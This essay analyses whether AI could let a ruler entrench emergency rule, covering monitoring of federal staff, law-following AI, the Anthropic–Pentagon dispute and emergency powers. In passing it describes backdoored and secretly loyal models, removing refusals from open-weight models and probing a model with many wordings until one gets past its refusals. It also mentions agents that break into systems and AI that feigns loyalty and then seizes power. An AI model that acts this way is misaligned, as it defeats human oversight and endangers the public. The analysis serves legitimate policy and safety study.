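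The American president has gained more power over who leads federal agencies. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he could remove the commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission and other "independent" agencies without cause, as Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) explains. AI may also help agencies choose ordinary staff. In August the government's personnel office advised that tools for evaluating job applicants probably did not need its stricter risk controls, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). The advice concerned routine hiring, but software that scores applicants for competence could also score them for political loyalty.

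So far, the US government has kept its enforcement officers. While the Education Department lost more than 45 percent of its employees, the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, lost only about 1 percent. According to GAO, the hiring limits allowed exemptions for immigration enforcement, national security and public safety. This mainly reflects the president's priorities, but it also means his government did not treat those officers as replaceable.

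A small force also poses dangers to a ruler. Each of the 40 knows that the ruler cannot do without them. A technician who can command ten thousand armed drones is also a greater threat than any one of the officers those drones replaced, because the technician could seize power rather than just refuse orders. The ruler could divide access among several people, but would then need all of them to cooperate again.

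### Monitoring the people who remain

A ruler who cannot replace officials or choose them all can still watch them. Rozenshtein describes how AI might let one president control nearly three million federal employees. Presidents have always struggled to do this. Harry Truman joked that Dwight Eisenhower, a general, would sit in the Oval Office, say "Do this! Do that!" and find that nothing happened. A president can attend to perhaps 30 issues, and officials decide the rest.

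Rozenshtein imagines a model trained on everything a president has said or signed. Agencies could run every memo and agenda through it to check that it matched his priorities. The model could even produce a presidential opinion on wetlands permits or organic labels, which no president has time to consider. Lawfare, a legal analysis site, gives the example of a Treasury employee who asks the model whether her email complies with the president's guidance. She may have no wish to resist him, and the model would also remove delays caused by honest uncertainty about what he wants.

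No government is known to have built such a model, but in 2025 Trump's administration took steps towards monitoring its staff. In January it sent them an email offering deferred resignation, and Rozenshtein says that DOGE used Llama 2, a free model from 2023, to sort the replies. In February it emailed employees again, asking them to list about five things they had done in the past week. Three people told NBC that a language model would judge from the answers whether each person's work was critical (NBC Bay Area, *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers*).

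The FBI, the State Department and the Defense Department resisted the plan by telling their staff not to reply, even though close allies of Trump ran some of these agencies. The personnel office then told agencies that replying was voluntary. A model cannot assess replies that staff do not send, so managers could obstruct the monitoring as they could any other order.

In April 2025, Reuters reported a more direct case, in which Trump appointees at the Environmental Protection Agency reportedly told managers that DOGE was using AI to search staff messages for language hostile to Trump or Musk (*Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say*, published by KSL). Reuters could not confirm that anyone had switched the system on. The agency said it was not using AI with DOGE to make personnel decisions, but did not directly address whether it was monitoring messages.

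It may not have mattered to the staff whether the system existed, since one manager told them to be careful what they said, typed and did. An employee who believes they are being monitored will not ask a colleague whether an order is legal, or look for others who want to object. Monitoring can therefore stop a cascade like those in Granovetter's model by making the first few people afraid to speak, without the government dismissing anyone.

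Monitoring could also expose friction, such as a clerk who takes nine days over deportation cases and two over everything else. Software that logs every file could detect this by comparing dates, without interpreting the cases. This requires far less advanced AI than replacing the clerk, and much of it requires no AI.

This monitoring also limits what the ruler can learn. Once everyone knows that software reads their messages, loyal and disloyal staff write the same things, and he can no longer tell from the messages who would refuse. Officials who might have warned him that a policy was failing will keep quiet as well. Someone must also act on what the software finds, and the ruler still has to find a replacement for any engineer he dismisses.

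Monitoring is least useful against people who refuse openly and are hard to replace. The military lawyers in Seoul objected directly to their superiors, so the generals would have learned nothing new from software that read the lawyers' messages.

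## Whether AI systems would refuse unlawful orders

Much of the software that governments use for enforcement cannot refuse an order. The face recognition system in the Moscow metro matches faces against a list and does not assess whether the resulting arrest is lawful. For such systems, premise 5, that the AI will not refuse, is already true. The premise is less certain for the more capable systems needed to run a ministry or a prison. A system that can interpret a complicated order and carry it out alone can usually also recognise when the order is illegal. Whether it then refuses depends on how its developers trained it and on who can change that training.

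### Loyalty to one leader

Forethought expects developers to face pressure to build AI systems that follow laws and ethical norms as well as instructions, especially for the army and the government. It does not expect AI systems to obey one leader by default, but it gives several reasons why leaders might overcome this pressure.

Even leaders with no plan to seize power would push for obedient AI systems, for ordinary reasons such as getting their policies carried out. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president deploys AI throughout the executive branch and insists that it put presidential directives first, with minimal legal checks. The press protests and officials resign, but the courts let the president go ahead.

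Specifying the right behaviour is also hard. A head of state has legitimate authority to give orders, and few generals want weapons that dispute orders. In another scenario, an army that fears a foreign rival hurriedly buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. Forethought noted in 2025 that existing military AI only followed instructions, while human operators were responsible for keeping within the law. To prevent a coup, a system would sometimes have to refuse an order that its commander insisted was legal, and people may not trust a machine to make that judgement.

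These are cases of open loyalty. A *secretly loyal* system appears to serve the institution that uses it but works for someone else, most likely a senior executive at an AI company. Forethought describes how the executive could replace the company's engineers with AI systems that openly obey the executive, so that no human engineer has to agree to the later steps. The executive then orders these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation does the same to its successor, and eventually an army buys robots that run on one of these secretly loyal systems.

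In April 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to make a prominent AI system secretly loyal to one person without anyone noticing. But hidden behaviour can survive standard safety training. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. The model still did this after safety training. However, a trigger based on the date is much simpler than loyalty to a person, and the researchers knew what to look for.

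Secret loyalties in AI systems endanger rulers as well as citizens. Someone who took control of AI in an emergency and dismissed the soldiers would rely on machines that might obey whoever had trained them.

### Experiments with improper instructions

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave people and language models the same improper instructions. The task was to report die rolls for someone else, who earned more for higher reported numbers, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for this task. They then gave instructions to another 975 people, who were offered payment for following them, and to four models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3.

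When told to cheat as much as possible, Llama complied 79 percent of the time and the other three models 98 percent. Most people refused and reported honestly, although it cost them money. In a second task, the agents declared income taxed at 35 percent, with the tax going to the Red Cross. The models followed about 60 percent of the instructions to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, people followed only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully.

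In the same study, a general reminder about fairness and integrity did less to prevent cheating than an explicit ban on misreporting, which worked best at the end of the user's own instructions. Such reminders would be little help in an emergency, because the ruler or someone working for the ruler would write the instructions.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much more obedient machines would be than soldiers. The people in it could refuse and lose only a small payment, with no officer watching and no risk of prison. In Milgram's experiment, where an authority figure stood nearby, 65 percent of volunteers obeyed to the end, about the same rate as the models in the tax task. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and misreporting a die roll is very different from arresting someone.

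People also cheated far more when they could get a dishonest result without explicitly asking for it, which matters more for enforcement. In an earlier part of the research, 597 people either reported their own die rolls or delegated the reporting to a machine. About 95 percent of those who reported for themselves were honest. Of those who had to give the machine an explicit rule for each number, about 75 percent told it to be honest. Of those who only had to turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 percent chose honesty.

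A ruler could do the same. A policing system given the goal of keeping a square empty might detain everyone who walks towards the square, without anyone having given an unlawful order that a court could later condemn. Vague orders in Seoul gave officers room to do very little, but a machine that pursues a vague goal as hard as it can might do much more.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half of them American and half Chinese, on 576 requests for help with gaining power and 192 comparison requests that models also tend to refuse but that would not shift any power. It counted a reply as a refusal only if the reply gave no significant help.

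| What the user wanted | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| To gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| To reduce someone else's power without gaining any | 14.5% |
| To take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| – from an individual | 13.8% |
| – from a whole society | 41.3% |
| Something unrelated to power (comparison) | 20.3% |

The models helped more often than they refused, even when the user wanted to take power from a whole society. But their refusals reflected more than general caution, because they refused more often as the target grew from one person to a society, and the comparison requests showed no such trend. All 24 models refused power grabs more often than the other two kinds of power request. The models' average refusal rates ranged from 1.3 to 35.2 percent, so a user who wanted help could choose a more compliant model.

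Refusals were also more likely when the user claimed to be an AI agent, and for power grabs the odds of refusal roughly doubled. This might matter in an automated ministry, where many instructions would come from other AI systems. But whoever ran the ministry could have the agents claim to be people.

These figures don't measure how often a model would refuse an illegal order. The requests specified no method, so the model had no openly illegal act to object to. They also came from ordinary users asking for advice, whereas a ruler would claim legal authority and might use a specially trained model. Martorell and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which could have changed some answers. A model that refuses in words may also still help. In one reply reported in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), about a government tool for suppressing protests, the model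 began by refusing and then explained how such a tool would identify the organisers.

### AI that follows the law

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter proposed *law-following AI* in the *Fordham Law Review* in 2025. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains their argument that developers should design advanced AI agents to reject illegal actions, even when those actions would serve the people the agents work for. The proposal is modeled on the law on human agents, who remain responsible for their own crimes. A driver who helps to rob a bank cannot escape conviction by saying that an employer ordered it. Without that rule, employers could profit from crimes by having others commit them.

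An AI system designed to refuse unlawful orders would work out which actions an order required and check whether any of them broke the law. It would not need to judge the ruler's motives or have moral views of its own. This partly answers the complaint about officials who follow their consciences, because the law is a public standard that a legislature can change.

Lawmakers wrote the law with people in mind. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, a police officer may note who walks past one street corner, but a system that combined millions of such notes would have a record of where everyone had been, even if each note was legal.

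The designers of a law-following system would also have to decide whose interpretation of the law it follows. If it accepted the opinions of the government's lawyers, the ruler could appoint lawyers who would approve the order. In 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department advised the CIA that it could lawfully waterboard prisoners, and a system bound by their opinion would have obeyed an order to do so. The department later withdrew the advice.

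Waiting for a court would be safer but often too slow, as it was in Hawaii. The system could instead predict what a court would decide, but someone has to choose how likely an order must be to be illegal before the system refuses it. Suppose it refuses any order that is more likely than not to be illegal, and a ruler splits a plan into ten orders, each with a 40 percent chance of being illegal. The system carries out all ten. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten are legal is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. Refusing orders at a much lower probability of illegality would prevent this, but it would also stop the system from closing a failing bank under an emergency law that no court had yet interpreted.

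Splitting up the work causes a similar problem even when the law is clear. An AI system that is given only a form to process has no illegal act to refuse, like the Dutch clerks who registered Jewish families before anyone had ordered deportations. The system may also depend on the ruler for its facts. On the night of martial law in Seoul, anyone with a phone could find out that parliament had voted to lift it. An AI system whose only source of news was the defence ministry could have gone on enforcing martial law if the ministry had not told it about the vote.

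### When emergency law has made the order legal

Suppose a president declares an emergency and orders a law-following AI system to hold an opposition leader for thirty days without a court hearing. Whether the system obeys depends on how the president obtained the power.

If the order plainly breaks the constitution, the system refuses. Yoon's orders to remove lawmakers plainly broke it, because the constitution gave parliament the right to end martial law and he could not take that right away by decree. A system that had the facts could have refused without waiting for the Constitutional Court to rule.

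In Hawaii in December 1941 the answer was much less clear. The governor had signed the declaration of martial law, and the Supreme Court did not rule on the military trials until 1946. A system that predicted that ruling might have refused to hold civilians for trial by the army. But a system that predicted the courts perfectly would also have helped the army remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast, because the same court upheld their exclusion in 1944 in *Korematsu v. United States*.

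The hardest case is a president with valid emergency powers, whom law-following AI would restrain less than human staff do. If the constitution allows an emergency, parliament approves it, and a decree permits detention without a hearing, an order to detain someone this way is legal and the system would carry it out. It would probably do so more thoroughly than human officials, who might lose a file or warn the family. In Turkey, such a system could have processed most of the emergency dismissals without objecting.

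One response is to judge orders against international law as well. The main UN treaty on civil and political rights lets governments suspend many rights in an emergency, but never the ban on torture. A system that followed the treaty would refuse to torture the opposition leader, but might still hold the leader for thirty days.

Developers could also tie the system to the law as it stood before the emergency. Such a system would have ignored the constitutional changes that Turkey made under its emergency. But it would also ignore a newly elected parliament that tried to repair the damage, as Hungary's did in 2026, unless someone could tell it which changes were legitimate. A ruler would have a strong incentive to control whoever had that power.

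The remaining option is for developers to train the system to refuse certain acts even when the law permits them. That would cover the hardest case, but it would also let developers veto lawful actions by an elected government.

Law-following AI would be most useful at the end of an emergency. When Hungary's emergency powers lapsed in May 2026, a law-following system would have stopped enforcing any decree that parliament had not turned into ordinary law. This favours the weak claim over the strong one, because elections and court rulings would still take effect. But this safeguard works only as long as the ruler does not alter the system.

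### Who can remove a refusal

An AI system's developer can remove its refusals. According to Forethought, AI companies already have "helpful-only" versions of their models, which have few safeguards and are available to some employees. Companies also have good reasons to reduce refusals. In 2025, Anthropic's model Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. The fix was sensible because a public health agency needs to discuss dangerous diseases, but a company could remove a refusal that protects people in much the same way.

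A government can also pressure the developer, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic in 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the main facts, most of them undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military work prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses".

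Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two. It said that Claude could not reliably carry out autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written to address the kinds of surveillance AI made possible. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, or he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military work. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

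Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he stressed that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation.

According to *Anthropic vs. the Pentagon*, spokesman Sean Parnell said the Pentagon had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons but would not let any company dictate operational decisions. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that backed the government in court, argued that a company may refuse to do business with the military but cannot expect to keep a veto over lawful operations once its product is part of military systems.

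This is a reasonable argument in normal times, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. In an emergency, though, "all lawful uses" has the same weakness as law-following AI, because every decree that makes a new kind of surveillance lawful also makes the contract allow it.

The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's response. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different law, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.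 Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court majority held that Anthropic's ability to shape Claude through training could count as a supply chain risk whatever the company's motives. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that the company replacing Anthropic would also have to accept the government's demands or risk a designation. If the ruling stands, training a model to refuse certain government orders could give the government legal grounds to exclude its maker, which may discourage developers from doing it.

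No AI system is known to have refused an order in this dispute, so it is evidence about whether a company will refuse and what a government can do in response. The two restrictions existed only in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, or alter Claude or shut it down once the Pentagon had it. If an official had ignored the contract, Claude's training would have been the only possible obstacle.

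Replacing an AI supplier takes longer than dismissing an official. In June, more than three months after Trump's order, the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. Yoon's attempt failed within hours, so a ruler in his position could not have waited for a new supplier. But Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, so a ruler with a year to prepare could install one of their models beforehand.

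A government may be able to stop an AI model from refusing its orders without the developer's help or permission. The developers of *open-weight* models publish the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download and change them. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) examined 13 open models and found that refusal depended largely on one pattern in each model's internal activity. Removing this pattern stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests and had little effect on their other abilities.

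Governments can add refusals too. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) argues that authoritarian censorship carries over into the safeguards of language models. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that states and companies can impose their own political agendas using the methods for making AI safe. A model that refused to help citizens organise a strike, for example, would serve the ruler.

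### Agents that act outside their instructions

Premise 5 could also fail because AI systems are unreliable. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems without authorisation. A ruler whose police consisted of such agents could not be sure that they would do what he wanted and nothing else.

A malfunction would be a poor substitute for refusal. A soldier who refuses to shoot protects the intended victim, but a malfunctioning machine might just as easily shoot someone the ruler wanted to spare. Forethought also considers a coup in which the AI systems only pretend to share the leader's aims. Such a coup might succeed at first, until the AI systems seized power for themselves, ending the leader's rule without returning control to the public.

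If AI agents were unreliable, a careful ruler would still need people to monitor them and shut them down when they went wrong, and those people could refuse to help. A less careful ruler might accept the risk of relying on the agents, particularly in the first days of an emergency, when losing power would seem the greater danger.

### Copies that decide alike

Officers differ in background, courage and knowledge, whereas a thousand machines may all run the same model. Forethought notes that an entire AI workforce could derive from a few systems, so a hidden loyalty in one of them could spread to every machine.

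In the chain model, an order gets through far more often when everyone in the required posts makes the same decision than when each decides independently. Copies of one AI model would share blind spots, so if one accepted a false legal justification, the others probably would too. Their decisions would not match exactly, because they would see different information and their answers vary somewhat at random.

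Copies of an AI model that make the same decisions could also refuse an order together. A human mutiny needs someone to go first, and in Granovetter's model it can easily stop with that person. If an AI model were trained to reliably refuse to fire on crowds, every machine running it would refuse without having to watch the others. This would be a stronger check than any army has provided, if the training held up and nobody could change it.

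But a ruler can test a model before relying on it. Suppose the model refuses 90 percent of the possible wordings of an unlawful order. A ruler who tries 20 independent wordings on a private copy has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.9^20), and can then send that wording to every machine. Trying 20 wordings on a colonel would be much riskier, because the colonel would remember the first one and might report it.

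Rulers could also compare suppliers. In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people chose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest one if it was a machine. Using models from several companies would make refusals more independent, but only if the ruler could not drop the models that refused. The models might still fail together, since all 24 in PowerBench ranked the three kinds of power request in the same order.

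A refusal in a private test also has no effect on anyone else. When a few tank crews changed sides in Moscow in 1991, other soldiers and the crowd could see it. If a copy of a model refused an order inside a defence ministry, the ruler could delete it and try another, and nobody outside would know.

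## Why an emergency about AI differs from earlier ones

In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the steel mills in the United States to stop a strike from interrupting production during the Korean War. The seizure gave him control of steel production but no additional police officers or clerks to enforce his orders. The Supreme Court ruled against him in June, and he returned the mills with no more power over Americans than he had before the seizure.

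A government that seized the most capable AI systems in an emergency would gain much more than governments did in earlier ones, because the systems are also a means of enforcement and administration. It might seize them for safety, because they could break into hospital computers or help someone design a virus, but the same systems could also read intercepted messages, process detention orders and write the software that guides drones.

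### When the thing seized can also enforce the seizure

Securing a dangerous AI system means guarding the building, letting few people in and telling outsiders little. A ruler who wanted to use the system against opponents would want the same measures, so outsiders could not easily tell which purpose the measures served.

An emergency order that restricted the best AI models to the government would also weaken journalists, opposition parties and court staff, who increasingly use AI to search documents and check what officials tell them. They would be left with worse models than the government's. The army that ran Hawaii had guns, but it had no advantage over Judge Metzger in reading the law.

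The AI a government takes over in an emergency would still supply only part of what it needs for enforcement. Seizing a data centre does not provide cameras, drones or prison guards, and arrests are still hard to automate. Governments already have plenty of surveillance software. A seizure would add most in office work, hacking and planning.

Whether a government could use a dangerous AI system for enforcement depends on why the system is dangerous. A system that ignores instructions would be bad at policing, and a sensible government would switch it off. If the system is dangerous because it obeys anyone, including terrorists, it would obey the government too. In a mixed case, a government might use AI it trusts to hunt for copies of AI it doesn't, and it would then have a good safety reason to search computers all over the country.

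In the United States, the military had the most capable systems before anyone declared an emergency over them. In May 2026 eight leading AI companies agreed to put their systems on its classified networks (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). In a memorandum on AI in national security signed on 5 June, Trump told agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and to guard the models and their data centres against foreign theft (Government Executive, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026). These are reasonable aims for any army, but they mean the same agencies would both use the systems and protect them.

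### Whether the danger ever passes

Rozenshtein argues that AI threats, unlike wars, do not end, because AI helps attackers more than defenders. In his example of the 48-hour attack, the president relies on a law about economic emergencies, the Defense Production Act and powers claimed directly from the Constitution, and the monitoring system stays in place afterwards. He expects each emergency to leave behind equipment that can be used in the next.

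He oversimplifies when he describes earlier emergencies as rare and limited in time. He himself mentions that the United States has more than 40 national emergencies in force, and that the authorisation to use military force that Congress passed after 9/11 still applies. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* cites an older count by the Brennan Center, a legal institute, in which 25 American emergencies had lasted ten years or more. The oldest, which blocks Iranian government property, dates from 1979.

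Such emergencies may last partly because they take few people to enforce. Blocking a foreign government's property takes some lawyers and bank staff, and most Americans never notice, whereas a curfew needs police on the streets every night, and everyone notices. Rozenshtein's claim therefore fits severe emergencies better than mild ones. If machines enforced the curfew, it might need few enough people to last as well, though the public would still notice it.

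Taiwan ended martial law in 1987, even though the threat from China, the original reason for it, has never gone away. In Hawaii, by contrast, martial law outlasted the threat of invasion. A ruler can use a threat as an excuse for as long as it lasts, but other people can still decide that the excuse is no longer good enough.

Some AI dangers would pass. If attackers entered the power grid through one software flaw, the power companies could fix it. Other dangers might grow. Suppose only three companies can build a model that helps people make biological weapons, and cheaper chips later let three hundred do it. A government that wanted to prevent this would have to watch more people every year. Few wartime powers had a justification that became stronger over time, so Rozenshtein has found a real difference here.

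### Who decides that the danger has passed

Rozenshtein adds that the president's AI systems might soon assess threats and determine what counts as an emergency. In another of his scenarios, a foreign military AI probes the electrical grid at 3:47 a.m. An American system calculates a 99.7 percent probability that this is preparation for an attack and disrupts the other country's military networks within three minutes. An officer learns of this at 3:51, and the leaders of Congress learn of it later that day from CNN.

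Nobody could question that 99.7 percent figure the way Metzger's court questioned Admiral Nimitz about a possible invasion. The system's designers might be unable to explain it, and secrecy rules would keep most people from asking. The law professor Ashley Deeks calls this combination a "double black box".

An automated system could also report a permanent danger without anyone lying. Rozenshtein notes that the federal cybersecurity agency's systems block more than a billion suspicious connection requests a year. An emergency that had to last until such activity stopped would never end. Even with no real attacks, a system that examined a billion events a day and wrongly reported one in ten million as an attack would report a hundred attacks a day.

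Rulers have always judged their own emergencies, though, and human advisers can mislead them too. Indira Gandhi suspected her Intelligence Bureau of doing so. An accurate AI system might even make it harder to exaggerate an emergency, because a president would have to hide or alter any report showing that the danger had passed. This helps only if someone outside the president's circle can see the report.

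An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework in which the National Security Agency decides which new systems count as "frontier" models. The agency uses a secret benchmark, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. The benchmark tests hacking ability, so there are good reasons to keep it from hackers. But if a later emergency order used the same definition, the public could not work out which systems it covered.

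### What the government would have to give back

Once Truman returned the steel mills, the government no longer had them. A model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are a file, so the government could return a model to its company and still keep a copy.

| What the government took | How it could give it back | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Delete its copies | A hidden copy, or a version retrained to obey the ruler |
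| Computing power | Return the buildings and chips | Ministries and police that depend on them |
| Staff | Release them from government work | Broken-up teams and lifelong duties of secrecy |
| Secrecy rules | Repeal them and open the records | Missing records, and facts too dangerous to publish |
| Data from monitoring | Delete it | Copies, and models trained on it |

An inspector's failure to find a copy of the weights is weak evidence that none exists. If companies kept improving their models, a copy from two years earlier would fall behind, and people could use newer systems to resist it, though it would still sort intercepted messages as well as before. But if the emergency had also stopped everyone else from developing AI, the old copy would remain one of the best models in the world, making it more valuable to a ruler.

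Computing power is the easiest item to return and to check. Data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, so outsiders can see who occupies them. Running an AI system for a whole government takes many chips, so a ruler with a hidden copy but no data centres could do much less with it. But ordinary services may come to depend on the same machines, which would make them harder to return. Magyar wanted several weeks just to replace Hungary's emergency decrees. A new government that inherited pensions, hospitals and police records running in seized data centres might need years.

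Releasing staff from government service is legally simple, but an AI company would not get its old team back if its engineers took other jobs after two years away. The only people who understood the government's changes to a model might be those who made them, so the next government would need their help to undo them.

Secrecy can outlast every other form of control. The US army ran the atomic bomb project in secret during the Second World War, then handed its laboratories and factories to a civilian commission at the start of 1947. But Congress made information about atomic weapons secret by law, whoever discovered it, and much of it is still secret. A government would have good reason to keep some of what it learned about dangerous AI secret too, but the same rules could also cover records of how officials had used AI on citizens, which should not be secret.

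Emergency rule can end without everything the government took going back to its former owners. If the government took a model because its maker had been reckless, the old distribution of power is part of the problem, and handing the model to a public body that courts and parliament could control might be better than returning it. But the ruler has to lose the ability to use AI systems against people, and computing power and access are the best places to start.

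### The case for acting quickly

Protect Democracy's *Presidential emergency powers, explained* (2024) says Congress approved emergency powers in advance, for events such as natural disasters and epidemics, because legislatures can be too slow. An AI emergency could move faster than either. Suppose a harmful program starts on one machine and doubles the number it runs on every hour. It is on 64 machines after six hours and nearly 17 million after 24. An official who could act alone in the first six hours might stop it, but a parliament that met the next morning would be too late.

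Market pressure is another argument for control. The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* argues that the profit motive prevents AI companies from stopping by themselves. It calls for the president to declare a national emergency and use war powers to take "just enough control" of companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI. It also argues that people who have sworn to uphold the constitution should decide whether anyone builds "god-like AI". The proposal's weakness is that enough control to stop a company from misusing a model may also let the government misuse it.

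For many dangers, the urgent step is to switch something off, which gives rulers little they could use to enforce their orders. But if AI agents were attacking the power grid at machine speed, human defenders would probably be too slow, and the government would need to run capable AI systems of its own, possibly for weeks, since attackers can wait and return.

Giving up control too early can also do harm. Suppose the government returns a model to a company, the company publishes the weights, and people then find that the model can help cause an epidemic. Nobody could recall the copies, so a hasty release could be as irreversible as a seizure.

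Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a model today carries a 2 percent risk of disaster, which six more months of safety work would remove. Suppose also that each month of emergency control carries a 1 percent risk that those in charge entrench themselves permanently. Waiting six months would then remove the 2 percent risk of disaster but add a nearly 6 percent risk of permanent rule, so it is worth doing only if the disaster would be at least about three times as bad as permanent rule. An epidemic that killed a billion people might well be that bad. If the weak claim is right and entrenched rulers would only be harder to remove, entrenchment would do less harm and waiting looks better.

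The same arithmetic supports emergency control in the first days. At 1 percent a month, one week adds a risk of about a quarter of one percent, which is small compared with most disasters that would justify an emergency. The risk builds up over months, probably faster than this calculation assumes, because a ruler needs time to automate the work that people are doing.

### American law and proposals in late 2026

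American presidents can already gain more than 130 emergency powers by declaring a national emergency, including the power to shut down communications facilities, according to Protect Democracy. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) traces these powers mainly to Congress, whereas many other countries provide such powers in their constitutions. So Congress could in principle narrow them by passing a law. Goitein also warns that leaders who want to rule by decree may find it irresistible to exploit or invent a crisis.

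The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth mentioned in his dispute with Anthropic, applies to "national defense". The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, points out that the president's authority under the act depends on what that phrase means. The legal definition extends beyond the military to emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure, so a president could argue that it covers an AI attack on the power grid.

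Trump's measures in 2026 mostly relied on cooperation. The June order states a policy of "working collaboratively with the private sector" (Federal Register, 2026). In September, six AI companies signed an accord with him on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump has called it "morally binding", a term with no legal meaning.

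The June memorandum on national security is firmer, but it directs agencies, not companies. It gave agency heads 90 days to end contracts with companies that showed a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policy, and it gave the Pentagon the same deadline to update its rules so that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command (Small Wars Journal, 2026). This requirement should prevent weapons from acting on their own, but it doesn't settle what they should do when the person at the top of the chain gives an unlawful order.

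In October Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other members named at the start were the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the director of the government's personnel office, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group reports to the president and his chief of staff.

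The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The members commissioned a study of AI risks, including "model control and accountability", but did not discuss new laws or rules. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, will build a system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches and other incidents.

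The task force has not taken control of any AI system, but its members come from the government agencies that handle intelligence, weapons and civil servants. The people who would hear first about a dangerous system therefore work for agencies that could use one. There are ordinary reasons to choose members from these agencies, which have the technical staff and the security clearances.

Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants Congress to go much further, called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December. The speech had no legal effect because only the president can declare a national emergency (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban the development and use of superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a federal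 regulator had set safety rules (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). It would also require the government to seek international agreements against building superintelligence anywhere.

The bill has been stalled in the Senate Commerce Committee since September. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Gioino reports that Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January. Even if both chambers passed it, the president could veto it.

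Despite the language of Sanders's speech, the proposed ban would be an ordinary law. It would require continuing inspection of companies and data centres, so it could last as long as any emergency, but a later Congress could repeal it. If the ban also bound the government, there would be no superintelligent system for a president to seize.

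## Whether anything else would end automated emergency rule

Premise 6 concerns a ruler who has seized the most capable AI systems in an emergency, and whose machines now do the work of everyone who might have refused. The premise is that nothing else would end this rule.

Autocrats have usually lost power to people close to them. The political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who fell by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008 in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). His count excludes leaders who lost elections or died of old age. Members of their own governments or armed forces removed 205 of the 303. Popular uprisings removed 32, public pressure for democracy 30, assassins 20 and foreign intervention 16. Many of the 205 fell partly because soldiers would not defend them, so obedient machines might have kept some of them in power.

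### The case for lock-in
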